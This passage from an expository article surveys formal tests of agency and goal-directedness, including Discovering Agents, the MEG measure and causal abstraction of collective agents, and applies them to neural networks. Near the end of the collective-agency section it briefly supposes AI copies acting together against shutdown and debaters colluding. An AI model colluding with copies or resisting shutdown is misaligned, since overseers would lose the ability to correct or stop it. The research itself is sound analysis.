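The answer depends on which candidates are on the lists. In another run, the marker headed for one balloon and then changed course for another. The devices scored 64.5 and agents that keep one goal scored 92.1, so the marker looked like a device. Agents that can switch goals scored 30.3, which made the same path look strongly like an agent's.

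The result also depends on which devices the test includes. Orseau and colleagues describe a version that includes every device a computer could simulate. Some of those devices are programs that plan towards a goal, so the agent explanation can outperform the device explanation by at most a fixed margin, however long the behaviour goes on. Penalising slow programs removes this limit, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because the penalty doesn't apply to the agents' planning. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

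### Changing the consequences

A rock that happens to be exactly the right size can block a pipe completely, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) use this example in *Discovering Agents* to argue that watching what a system does is not enough to tell whether it is an agent. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. William James's wall is a test of this kind because it changes what walking straight ahead achieves, and only Romeo changes his behavior in response.

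The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the cheese is usually on the left, or if the ice sends the mouse the wrong way 75% of the time, left becomes the better choice. A mouse that wants cheese and has time to learn about the change will switch to left.

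The procedure for finding agents is as follows:

1. List the variables and the mechanism of each, which is the rule by which its causes set its value. For the mouse's choice, the mechanism is the mouse's policy.
2. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, and let the system run long enough to adapt. If another mechanism changes in response, draw an arrow to it. Repeat this for every pair.
3. For each arrow, cut the effects of the variable at its start on everything downstream. If the response persists, that variable may matter for its own sake.
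4. Separately, cut the effects of the variable at the arrow's end. If the response disappears, the system was adapting because of what its choice would bring about.
5. If an arrow passes both checks, label the variable at its end a decision and the one at its start a goal.

The mouse's policy responds to changes in the ice only while the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese, so position is a means. Getting the cheese has no downstream effects to cut, and the mouse ignores changes in the cheese's location once its choice no longer affects where it goes. The procedure therefore labels the choice a decision and getting the cheese its goal.

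A thermostat fails this test. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known the heater would do this, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. They say the same of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, where the finished policy is frozen and only the training process adapts. Language models complicate this, because a model with fixed weights can still adapt to what it reads. If a copy changes its plan when told that the customer now wants a different program, it may pass the test without retraining.

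The procedure can also reveal influence that a diagram of the system leaves out. Some researchers had proposed rewarding a content recommender for the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of for real clicks, to remove its incentive to change people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that if the user model is built from past data, a change in how people react to recommendations would change the predictions, which would in turn change the recommender's policy. The recommender would still be adapting to how it influences people.

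Kenton and colleagues prove that their method finds the right decisions and goals under strong assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change. The basic search for arrows can take 90 × 256 = 23,040 comparisons for just ten on/off variables, and more once the analyst includes the mechanisms. The method can also be wrong about groups, since it merges a human and a robot with the same goal into one agent.

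### Measuring a goal in bits

Real systems rarely pursue goals perfectly, so a measure of degree is often more useful than a yes-or-no test. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

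This requires a prediction of how a goal-seeker of limited skill would behave. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues use the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything beyond the goal. For a single decision d in situation s, these policies have the form

π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β × E[U | d′, s]),

where E[U | d, s] is the expected utility of choosing d, and the sum runs over all n options d′. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes certain. The score is

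MEG = max over β of the average of [log₂ π_β(d | s) − log₂(1/n)],

where the average is over what the system really does. With several decisions, the terms add up, and the expected utility has to include the effects of later choices.

Suppose the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and the mouse can see it and goes toward it 90% of the time. Cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1. The best fit is β = ln 3 ≈ 1.1, which gives the correct choice a probability of 0.9. The average of log₂ π is 0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = −0.47, while random guessing gives −1, so the mouse scores 0.53 bits. A mouse that chooses correctly 80% of the time scores 0.28 bits, one that always chooses correctly scores 1, and one that moves at random scores 0.

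A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 1 bit, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because such consistent failure does not happen by chance, and they mention that the score could be given a minus sign in such cases. Doubling every utility does not change the score, because β halves to compensate. If the system cannot affect the utility, the score is 0.

When nobody knows a system's goal, the analyst can search a class of utility functions and take the highest score. If the system's choices affect next week only through what happens tomorrow, it will score at least as high for some goal about tomorrow as for any goal about next week. The analyst therefore doesn't need to look far ahead to find evidence of a goal, but may mistake a means to the goal for the goal itself, an error that Kenton and colleagues' procedure avoids.

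MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent must reach one corner without going over a cliff, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. They made a growing share of a good policy's moves random. As that share rose from 10% to 90%, the policy's score for the real task fell from 2.4 to 0.008 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and the highest score a neural network could find for any utility function fell from 26.1 to 0.09 nats.

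The gap between 2.4 and 26.1 is surprising, because the policy was mostly doing the real task. A likely reason is that the formula makes serious mistakes rarer than minor ones, whereas the random moves were chosen without regard to the cliff. A different utility function could fit that pattern of mistakes better.

Another experiment made the task easier by enlarging the target from one square to three. An optimal policy's score for the real task fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because many policies reach a large target, so success is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The search over other utility functions still found scores between 32 and 36, since the policy always headed for the nearest part of the target, as if only that part counted. For the one-square target, the search found a score of 34.3, less than the 37.8 for the known goal. The neural network used in the search can miss the best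 utility function, so its result is a lower bound.

### Goals that fit anything

A reward that is always zero is consistent with anything a system does, because it makes every action optimal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* as a classic problem in inferring goals from behaviour. MEG handles this case well. It gives a constant utility a score of 0, because such a utility provides no reason to prefer any action and so predicts random behaviour.

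A contrived utility function is harder to exclude, because one can reward a system for doing exactly what it does. For example, the two coins become perfect agents if the analyst treats "match" and "differ" as options and makes "match" the goal. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that any deterministic policy has the highest possible score for some goal about its own actions. They recommend defining goals over other variables, such as where the mouse ends up, and warn against scoring a language model on goals about its own text.

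*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) describes a system only by how likely each output is after any history of inputs and outputs. To interpret the system as an agent, an observer imagines an environment in which some event counts as success. The interpretation is consistent if no other behaviour would make success more likely to occur at least once in that environment. The imagined environment represents the system's beliefs, so it can be quite unlike the real one.

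The interpretation also has to stay consistent as the system receives new information. McGregor and colleagues prove that it does if the beliefs update by Bayes' rule under the added assumption that success has not happened yet. Suppose an agent's first move has a 90% chance of succeeding and taking it to place X, and otherwise takes it to place Y. The agent cannot tell X from Y. In X, pressing button A would bring another success, while in Y only button B would bring one. The agent should press B even though it is probably in X, because if it is in X, it has already succeeded.

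Under this definition, every system has at least one consistent interpretation. Any deterministic behaviour is even the only optimal behaviour under some interpretation, in which the system "believes" that any deviation would permanently ruin its chances. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo say that their work casts doubt on whether behaviour can separate agents from other systems in the way that Orseau and colleagues propose.

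The theorem shows that optimality alone cannot establish whether a level has goals. Orseau and colleagues' test also relies on simplicity, and a goal that specifies every move is no simpler than a device that makes those moves. McGregor and colleagues recognise that their framework lacks a criterion of this kind, so it cannot rank one consistent interpretation above another.

Another way to discount contrived goals is to measure how often a policy is a good solution for randomly chosen goals. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) draw reward functions at random and find a nearly optimal policy for each. Their score is the probability of getting a given policy this way divided by the probability of getting it by choosing a policy at random, and they estimate it with a classifier. In small simulated worlds with ten states, the most useful feature for telling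 the two kinds of policy apart was whether a policy stayed put, which randomly chosen policies did more often.

Xu and Rivera then fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2 7B model on maths problems, scoring either one random token or every token in each text. A classifier could use the resulting models' internal activity to tell them apart, even on a different set of problems. Xu and Rivera treat the one-token training as similar to having a distant goal, but the analogy is loose, and the classifier may only have learned to recognise a training method.

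### Does the frame decide the answer?

Abel and colleagues argue that no measurement of agency is independent of the observer. They start from a common definition on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. To apply each condition, the observer has to make a choice that facts about the system do not determine. The observer can count a person's stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings. A broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, unless the observer has a rule that excludes such goals. They call the full set of choices a reference frame.

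Kenton and colleagues say much the same about their own method. If the analyst's model of the icy floor includes the mouse's position but omits the cheese, the method labels the position as the goal. MacDermott and colleagues add that the method finds an agent only if someone has marked which variables are mechanisms, although one can draw the same causal model without those marks.

Abel and colleagues call the choice of frame arbitrary, which goes further than their argument supports. Speed also depends on a frame, but two people who agree on the frame will agree on which car is faster. Some frames also give much better predictions than others, and Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as one way to choose between them.

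In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In one of their examples, a mouse searches a grid that contains no cheese. In another, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it turns. Nothing the mouse does can affect the outcome, so its MEG is 0 however much it wants cheese. They are right that a score of 0 doesn't show the mouse lacks the goal. But MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of the evidence that a set of variables provides, and in these cases the variables provide none.

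Their argument about the content of goals is more damaging. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that piece, any cheese, protein or an end to hunger. If all these goals lead to the same moves in the experiment, they receive the same score. An experimenter can separate some of them, for instance by offering another kind of cheese, but finer distinctions will always remain untested.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would help. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks and trained classifiers to identify each network's task from its weights, but the classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence that networks do not encode goals, because very different weights can produce the same behaviour, and a goal might show up in a network's activity even if simple classifiers cannot find it in the weights.

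### Comparing levels

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures can be useful to people who state their assumptions. For example, an analyst can fix the border, the utility function and the data, then compare levels of description. The mouse that finds the cheese 90% of the time might always lead with its left foot, though either foot would do.

| What the analyst records | Highest possible MEG (bits) | MEG (bits) |
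|---|---|---|
| Direction and leading foot | 2 | 0.53 |
| Direction only | 1 | 0.53 |
| Leading foot only | 1 | 0 |
| Direction, but not where the cheese is | 1 | 0 |

The habit makes the mouse more predictable but doesn't raise its score, because the goal doesn't favour either foot. An analyst can therefore leave the foot out of the description without losing any evidence of the goal. If the cheese's position is left out, all of that evidence is lost, since the mouse then seems to turn left or right at random. So the measure rules out some levels, but it scores the levels with and without the foot equally, and the analyst needs another reason, such as simplicity, to prefer the coarser one.

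The analyst must also specify what counts as chance. Suppose a mouse picks at random among four exits, one of which leads to cheese. Its MEG is 0. If the analyst groups the exits into "cheese" and "no cheese" and treats the two groups as equally likely, the chance of finding cheese becomes one half, but the mouse still finds it only a quarter of the time. Its MEG rises to 0.19 bits, as if it were avoiding cheese. Effective information had the same problem, since unequal groups changed the weights between levels. The remedy is also the same, which is to assign the groups chance probabilities of ¼ and ¾, as the four exits imply.

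In any test based on behaviour, a system may fail because it lacks the ability rather than the goal. Comparisons that change one thing at a time also help with this problem. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B steer through grids to a target square. The model made more mistakes in grids that were larger or had more walls, as expected if difficulty caused them. Reflecting or rotating a grid, which leaves its difficulty the same, made no significant difference.

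They then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the target. When there was no door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes, it picked up the key in 67% of runs.

The goal of reaching the target does not by itself predict that the model would be drawn towards the key. The model might have had a second goal of collecting keys, or it might have wrongly believed that it would need one to reach the target. Its moves fit both explanations, because different combinations of goals and beliefs can lead to the same moves. Arghal and colleagues therefore also looked at the model's internal activity and decoded from it a rough map of where the model and the target were.

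## Treating a group as one agent: causal abstraction

Tests of goal-directedness usually examine one system at a time. Groups are harder to test because a group may seem to pursue a goal that none of its members has. For example, a company can compete for market share that none of its employees cares about. To treat the company as one agent, an analyst needs a simpler causal model in which the company makes a single decision. Causal abstraction provides a way to check that this model is faithful to the detailed one.

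### Two routes to one prediction

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that sets its value from the values of its causes. Intervening on a variable means replacing its rule with a fixed value. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) defines when a detailed and a coarse causal model count as models of the same system. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) makes the definition stricter and illustrates it with a vote.

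In their example, 99 people vote on a proposal, and the campaign for it can run either, both or neither of two advertisements. The detailed model has a variable for every vote. The voters fall into three groups of 33, and the advertisements affect everyone in a group in the same way, so the coarse model has only a total for each group. Three things connect the models:

- The variable alignment assigns detailed variables to each coarse variable, in this case 33 votes to each total.
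- The value map turns detailed values into coarse ones, in this case by counting the votes in favour.
- The intervention map matches interventions. Running an advertisement is the same intervention in both models. Fixing all 33 votes in a group, with 20 in favour, corresponds to setting its total to 20. Fixing one person's vote has no counterpart in the coarse model.

Suppose an advertisement gives each member of one group a 60% chance of voting in favour, independently of the others. An analyst can run the advertisement in the detailed model and count the votes, or run it in the coarse model and read off the total. Both routes should give an average of 19.8 votes, and the same probability for every total from 0 to 33. The coarse model is a valid abstraction if the routes agree for every permitted intervention i:

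P(τ(V) | do(i)) = P*(V* | do(ω(i))),

where V and V* are the detailed and coarse variables, τ is the value map and ω is the intervention map.

The closure defect compares similar routes over one time step. Causal abstraction extends the comparison to interventions on single variables, so it also rules out the ambiguous causes that Eberhardt and Lee objected to, such as total cholesterol.

### Adding a test for goals

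A valid abstraction need not contain an agent. A vote total, for example, has no goals. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, therefore combine causal abstraction with a test of rational response. Like Kenton and colleagues, they look at how each variable's mechanism responds to changes in the others. For a decision variable, the mechanism is a policy.

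The analyst proposes a utility function and a notion of rationality. Together, these determine which policies are rational for each setting of the other mechanisms. Jørgensen and colleagues mostly use best response, which allows only policies that maximise expected utility with everything else held fixed. A decision counts as an agent if its policy is among those allowed in every setting.

A constant utility allows every policy, so the paper also requires a non-trivial agent to respond differently to the same inputs in at least two settings of the other mechanisms.

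A group is then a collective agent if some valid abstraction represents its behaviour as a single decision that passes this test. The analyst has to identify the level and the goal together, because a proposed level fails if a model at that level mispredicts the effects of interventions or if the decision at that level does not respond rationally to the proposed goal.

### The actor and the critic

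Many AI systems that learn from rewards have an actor-critic design. The critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest predicted reward. In the simplest version, the actor chooses one action, which affects a state, which affects the reward.

Suppose there are two actions and two states. The reward is 1 with a probability of 10% in state 0 and 60% in state 1, and is otherwise 0.

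| | Chance of state 1 | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | 20% | (0.8 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.6) = 0.2 |
| Action 1 | 80% | (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.8 × 0.6) = 0.5 |

The critic minimises the squared difference between its prediction and the reward, so it predicts 0.2 and 0.5. The actor maximises the prediction for the action it takes, so it takes action 1.

Neither component aims at the reward. If we froze the critic's predictions and then removed the reward for action 1, the actor would still take action 1. The critic is scored only on accuracy, and it would score better if the actor took action 0, the worse action. When the reward has probability p, even the best prediction has an average squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for action 1 and 0.16 for action 0.

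If the effects of the two actions on the state are swapped, the critic's predictions become 0.5 and 0.2, and the actor switches to action 0. Jørgensen and colleagues' coarse model keeps the action, the state and the reward, but leaves out the critic. Its single agent takes whichever action has the higher expected reward, so it also chooses action 1 before the swap and action 0 afterwards. They prove that the two models agree for all values of the probabilities. The coarse model, with its one reward-maximising agent, is therefore a valid abstraction.

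Treating the group as one agent settles a puzzle about incentives. By the criterion in *Agent Incentives* (2021), an agent could have a reason to control something as a means to its goal only if a chain of causes runs from the agent's decision, through that thing, to its utility. The actor's action affects the critic's prediction for that action, and the critic's predictions affect the critic's error, but neither effect goes through the state. By this criterion, neither the actor nor the critic has a reason to influence the state, yet the system as a whole steers towards rewarding states.

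Kenton and colleagues credit the AI researcher Paul Christiano with raising the problem, using a diagram that treats only the critic as an agent. They replied that the system has two agents, so the single-agent criterion does not apply to it. They also noted that a coarser diagram with one agent has the expected incentive, because there the state lies between the action and the reward. But they did not justify using the coarser diagram. Jørgensen and colleagues did, by proving that the coarser diagram gives the same results as the detailed model for interventions on the action, the state and the reward.

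The proof assumes that the critic is right about both actions, but best response alone does not guarantee this. Suppose the critic predicts 0.2 for action 0 and 0 for action 1, when action 1 is actually better. The actor takes action 0, and the critic's prediction for that action is as accurate as possible. Neither can do better by changing alone, so the pair can stay with the worse action. Jørgensen and colleagues exclude this case by writing accurate predictions for both actions into the critic's equation. In practice, a learning system has to try each action often enough to learn its reward.

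### When a group is not one agent

Members who share a goal may still fail to form a collective agent. In another of Jørgensen and colleagues' examples, two agents each choose 0 or 1. Each receives 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing if their choices differ. If both are choosing 0, neither gains by switching alone, so they can stay there. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for both. The one-agent model therefore predicts one outcome where the detailed model allows two, so it is not a valid abstraction.

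The result changes if each agent assumes that the other will adapt. Both then choose 1, and the pair counts as one agent. So ten copies of a model with the same goal could be one agent or ten, depending on how each reasons about the others.

The same change would undo the result for the actor and the critic. A critic that anticipated the actor's reaction could lower its prediction for action 1 to 0.1. The actor would then take action 0. The critic's error would fall from 0.25 to 0.16, but the pair would no longer maximise the reward.

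Jørgensen and colleagues' Proposition 16 rules out collective agency under three conditions:

1. The coarse model is a valid abstraction, and every setting of its mechanisms corresponds to some intervention in the detailed model.
2. The value map loses nothing about the inputs to the coarse decision, so two different detailed inputs never become the same coarse input.
3. The detailed mechanisms behind the decision are independent, meaning that they stay the same whatever the other mechanisms are.

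Under these conditions, the coarse decision is not a non-trivial agent. Any two settings of the other coarse mechanisms have counterparts in the detailed model, and the group's members respond to the same inputs in the same way under both. Since the coarse model does not merge any inputs, the group as a whole also responds to the same inputs in the same way under both settings. A non-trivial agent would respond differently under at least some settings.

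However, these conditions allow a coarse model to drop an input. Suppose a wire turns on a lamp whenever a switch is up, and each experiment fixes the switch up or down. The wire always works the same way. A coarse model can leave out the wire and treat the lamp's state as a choice made in response to the rule that fixes the switch. This model gives the right answer whether someone sets the switch, the lamp or both, but it also makes the lamp a non-trivial agent whose goal is to match the switch. To exclude such cases, the proposition must also require the coarse decision to keep every input that the detailed decisions have.

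With this addition, the result covers a team of copies with fixed weights, as long as the analyst treats each copy's policy as its mechanism and keeps everything the copies read. Such a team can still read that the customer wants a different program and write that one instead, because what the copies read is an input and doesn't change their policies. By the same standard, a finished chess program also fails to count as a non-trivial agent, although it plays to win. The classification depends heavily on which variables the analyst labels as mechanisms, a complaint MacDermott and colleagues made about Kenton and colleagues' method.

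Jørgensen and colleagues present Proposition 16 as a first example of what a fuller theory could prove. They suggest that such results might give some assurance about debate, a safety method in which AI models argue against each other. Debate could fail if the models colluded. Proposition 16 is too weak to give this assurance, because two debaters with fixed policies meet the third condition even if training has taught both to support the same false answer.

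### Countries as agents

To see whether the approach works when fit is imperfect, Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens between them. Each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the world total, and a, b and d vary from person to person. Citizens benefit from some pollution at home but suffer from the total. An intervention, such as a tax or a campaign, lowers a by a different amount for each citizen. The simulation then finds the pollution levels at which no country would vote for a change, given what the others are doing.

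The coarse model treats each country as one agent with a utility of the same form, but with its own A, B and D. Maximising this utility gives

q = α/2 − δQ,

where α = A/B measures how much pollution the country wants and δ = D/B measures how far it cuts back when the world total rises. To connect the models, Jørgensen and colleagues had to learn which α each intervention produces:

1. For each country, they ran ten interventions that affected only citizens of other countries. They estimated δ from the way the country's pollution changed with the world total. For one voting rule, random dictator, they used an average of the citizens' own values instead.
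2. They trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions. Its input was the change in a for every citizen in the world, and its output was an α for each country.
3. They tested the predicted pollution on 500 new interventions. The baseline always predicted the pollution levels without any intervention.

They compared three voting rules. Under Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) voting, citizens report their preferences, payments make reporting honestly their best strategy, and the country picks the level with the highest total utility. Under median voting, the middle vote wins. Under random dictator, one randomly chosen citizen decides.

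| Voting rule | Baseline error | Model's error | Model compared with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG | 1.254 | 0.062 | 95% lower |
| Median | 1.248 | 0.142 | 89% lower |
| Random dictator | 4.645 | 5.077 | 9% higher |

The errors are average absolute errors, summed over the five countries.

VCG countries are agents because their citizens' utilities add up to a utility of exactly the form that the coarse model assumes. Any remaining error comes from learning the map. A country with median voting does what its middle voter wants, so the assumed form also fits until an intervention makes someone else the middle voter.

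The network fails under random dictator because it could not predict each country's goal in advance. Each country is still a perfect agent every time, because it acts exactly on its dictator's utility, which also has the assumed form. An analyst who included the dictators' identities in the model could predict the outcome exactly.

The two successes are weaker evidence than they appear. Setting α = 2(q + δQ) for each country makes the coarse model reproduce any pollution levels, so a flexible enough network could fit any voting rule that predictably turned preferences into pollution, even if the countries had no goals. For VCG, the algebra establishes the countries' goals independently of the fit. For other rules, a harder test would let each country's α depend only on its own citizens, so that the model had to predict the country's reactions to changes abroad. Another test would compare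 the results with those of a network that predicts pollution directly, much as Orseau and colleagues compared agents with devices.

### What philosophers require of a group agent

Philosophers often require more of an agent than predictable behaviour. *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016) summarises Christian List and Philip Pettit's 2011 view that an agent needs states that represent how the world is, states that motivate it, and the capacity to process both and act on them. List and Pettit argue that companies, trade unions, governments and universities can meet these conditions. The members need not share the group's beliefs or desires.

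Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency. The group has to pursue its purposes flexibly, its members have to go along with this, and the group has to be able to make commitments. It also needs a voice that its members authorise and a way of constructing that voice.

Jørgensen and colleagues require none of this. The simulated countries have no spokesperson and cannot make promises. In the actor-critic system, the critic's predictions are the obvious candidate for a belief, but the coarse model leaves them out. The abstraction therefore shows that the actor and critic together act as a reward-seeker would, but it omits the part that someone would inspect to find out whether the pair represents anything. Such an abstraction is enough to predict how a group will react to a tax, but not to decide whether one can hold the group to an agreement.

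The two approaches are closer on whether group agents are real. List (2021) counts corporations, courts and states among the collectives that can be goal-directed agents. According to Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, List's reason is that social science represents them this way and could not otherwise make sense of their behaviour. This argument also justifies a description by what it explains. The philosopher Manuel Velasquez objects that only conscious individuals literally have intentions, and that groups have them only in an "as-if" sense. Jørgensen and colleagues can accept the "as-if" label, since they do not claim to capture everything philosophers mean by agency.

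### What the analyst has to supply

The method needs a causal model of the detailed system, including how each mechanism responds to the others. In a simulation the equations are known, but to build such a model for a company or a team of language models, an experimenter would have to change the conditions, wait for everyone to adapt, and repeat this many times. The models also describe only settled behaviour, and agents that learn alongside each other can keep cycling through strategies in response to one another.

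The analyst has too much freedom in choosing the intervention map. Beckers and Halpern describe two models of a pair of switches, one in which the second switch copies the first and one in which the switches are independent. Suppose the only allowed interventions are setting the first switch in the copying model and setting both switches to the same value in the independent model. If the analyst matches these interventions, each model counts as a transformation of the other under a loose definition, even though they describe different systems. To prevent this, Beckers and Halpern derive the intervention map from the value map. Jørgensen and colleagues leave the choice open because they think any restriction should depend on the context. Their voting simulation shows that a good fit can mean little when the choice is left open.

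The analyst also proposes the group, and the method only checks the proposal. Each detailed variable can belong to at most one coarse variable, as in constructive abstraction, which *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) calls perhaps the paradigmatic kind of abstraction. So one action cannot count towards the decisions of two groups in the same model, even though an employee's work might serve both a company and a trade union. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of valid abstractions that do not divide the variables into clusters this way, but they do not yet come with a test for goals.

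Real groups will rarely fit exactly, so someone has to decide how much error is acceptable. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) measures the largest gap between the two routes over all permitted interventions. The researcher chooses the distance measure, because people care about different variables. The paper also offers an average that gives little weight to unlikely ways of carrying out an intervention. For example, someone who sets a room to 70°F need not consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest.

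Jørgensen and colleagues use the average error in their simulation, which suits pollution forecasts but is riskier for deciding whether AI systems form a collective agent. Ten copies of a system might work separately on almost every task but act together when someone tries to shut them down. A model of ten separate agents would then have a tiny average error. Its largest error would reveal that the copies sometimes act together, but only if the analyst included a shutdown among the interventions.

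## What the tools find inside neural networks

Neural networks are convenient for testing these tools because an analyst can read every number in a network, change any of them and run it again, which nobody can do with a brain or a company. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) argue in *Causal Abstraction* that experiments can therefore test claims about networks more rigorously than claims about weather or economies. But the analyst has to choose how to divide a network into parts, moments and states before applying any measure.

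### Parts, steps and states

A transformer processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and other blocks then process each token separately. Some models split these blocks into experts, only a few of which work on any one token. An analysis could treat neurons, heads, experts or whole layers as the system's parts. It could also use directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

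A time step could be a move to the next layer, the next token, or the next turn of a conversation. Moving through the layers is a fixed calculation, called a forward pass, which ends with a probability for every possible next token. The surrounding software then usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities.

Causal emergence in Hoel's first sense requires effective information (EI) to rise when states are grouped. EI equals (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n, where n is the number of states. In a forward pass determinism is already 1, and grouping states reduces log₂ n, so EI can rise only if degeneracy falls. When the software draws tokens at random, determinism is below 1, so grouping can raise it too.

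Suppose a model has three words for "yes" and one for "no". After any "yes" word it draws one of the three at random, and after "no" it always repeats "no". This is the random four-state chain, so grouping the three "yes" words raises EI by removing randomness. If the software always picks the most likely word instead, all three "yes" words might lead to the same one, and grouping them then gives the same gain by removing degeneracy. The reason for the gain therefore depends on a software setting, even though the network is the same.

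A neuron's activity is a real number, so the analyst also has to sort it into bins. Suppose a connection passes on its input unchanged, and the input is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Its EI is 3 bits with 8 equal bins and 8 bits with 256, and it grows without limit as the bins get finer.

Bins can also make an exact calculation look random. If the connection doubles its input, a value from the lowest of 8 bins can end up in either of the two lowest output bins. Bins also create degeneracy by merging different values. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a transformer with random initial weights and exact arithmetic almost surely gives every input text its own internal state at every layer. If an analyst intervenes only by choosing among a finite set of texts, there is no degeneracy for a macro level to remove, so any gain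 in EI would come from the bins.

### Effective information during training

In *Examining the causal structures of deep neural networks using information theory* (2020), Mattsson, Michaud and Hoel adapted EI to feedforward networks. They set every neuron in a layer to an independent random value, recorded the next layer's activity, and calculated the mutual information between the two layers' joint states.

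For a single connection to a neuron with an S-shaped response, EI is highest when the weight is about 2.72. A weaker connection barely affects its target, while a stronger one pushes the target to one end of its range for most inputs. The largest weights in a network therefore do not necessarily give the most precise control.

Mattsson and colleagues tracked effective information (EI) while training two kinds of very small network, with three runs of each. One classified iris flowers from four measurements, using two hidden layers of five neurons. The other recognised the digits 0 to 4 in images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels, using two hidden layers of six neurons. EI changed most when the error was falling fastest and levelled off once the networks began to overfit their training data. When they added hidden layers that the digit network did not need, those layers changed very little during training.

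Mattsson and colleagues also split a layer's EI into sensitivity minus degeneracy. Sensitivity is the sum of the EI of each connection taken alone, and degeneracy is that sum minus the EI of the whole layer. They describe degeneracy as a measure of how hard it is to work out the input from the output, but their formula can give a high degeneracy even when this is easy. If ten neurons all copy one input, with 8 bins, each connection carries 3 bits, so the sensitivity is 30 bits, while the layer's EI is 3 bits. The degeneracy is then 27 bits, even though any one of the outputs reveals the input perfectly. The practical synergy score has the same fault of counting redundant information repeatedly.

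The study did not compare macro levels, so it provides no evidence about causal emergence in networks. The method is also hard to scale. Six neurons with 8 bins each have 262,144 joint states, and Mattsson and colleagues used ten million random samples to get stable values. A layer of 1,000 neurons would have about 10⁹⁰³ joint states. Zhang and Liu, and later Yang and colleagues, instead used neural networks to find macro variables with high EI in data from other systems.

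### A border and a grain from integrated information

Unlike EI, integrated information theory can be used to look for the border and the grain together. Albantakis and colleagues did this for their simulated creature, whose brain has two sensors, three hidden elements (A, B and C) and two motors. They used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly mutates networks and keeps the successful ones, to produce a version that handles 97.7% of the falling blocks correctly. They then designed the 72 logic gates by hand to do the same job, taking four steps for each step of the original, so they knew in advance that the gates had a good macro description.

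The calculation goes as follows:

1. Choose a set of elements and a grain, and hold everything outside the set fixed.
2. For each group of elements in the set, work out how its current state constrains the previous and next states of the others. Keep only constraints that go beyond those of the group's parts. For example, A being on guarantees that B comes on next, and B being off gives C a 75% chance of coming on. Together they guarantee that both B and C come on.
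3. Cut the connections from one part of the set to the rest, and measure how much the constraints change. Φ is the change produced by the cut that matters least.
4. Repeat this for other sets and grains. The set and grain with the highest Φ give the border and the level.

A, B and C have a Φ of 0.213 at the macro level, while the 43 gates that make them up have a Φ of 0.032. The least damaging cut is the same at both levels. At the gate level it affects only the two gates it separates, but at the macro level it also weakens constraints among A, B and C.

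The sensors and motors lie outside the border because they are connected to the rest in only one direction, and any set with such a one-way division has a Φ of zero. On this theory, the autonomous system is just the three hidden elements, and the creature's sensors and motors belong to its environment.

The reported values are for a single state of the brain. Even for that state the search was incomplete, because 43 gates have almost nine trillion subsets. Albantakis and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller set, or a grain between the two they examined, might have a higher Φ. When they traced the causes of one movement back through time, the strongest contributions came every fourth step, from the gates through which A, B and C send their output. They suggest that bottlenecks like these could be used to find a candidate grain without searching every option.

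Nobody could calculate Φ this way for a large language model, but a forward pass taken alone has a Φ of zero, however capable the model is, because it runs in one direction. Each new token then becomes part of the next input, which creates a loop, so a system that includes the transcript could have a positive Φ.

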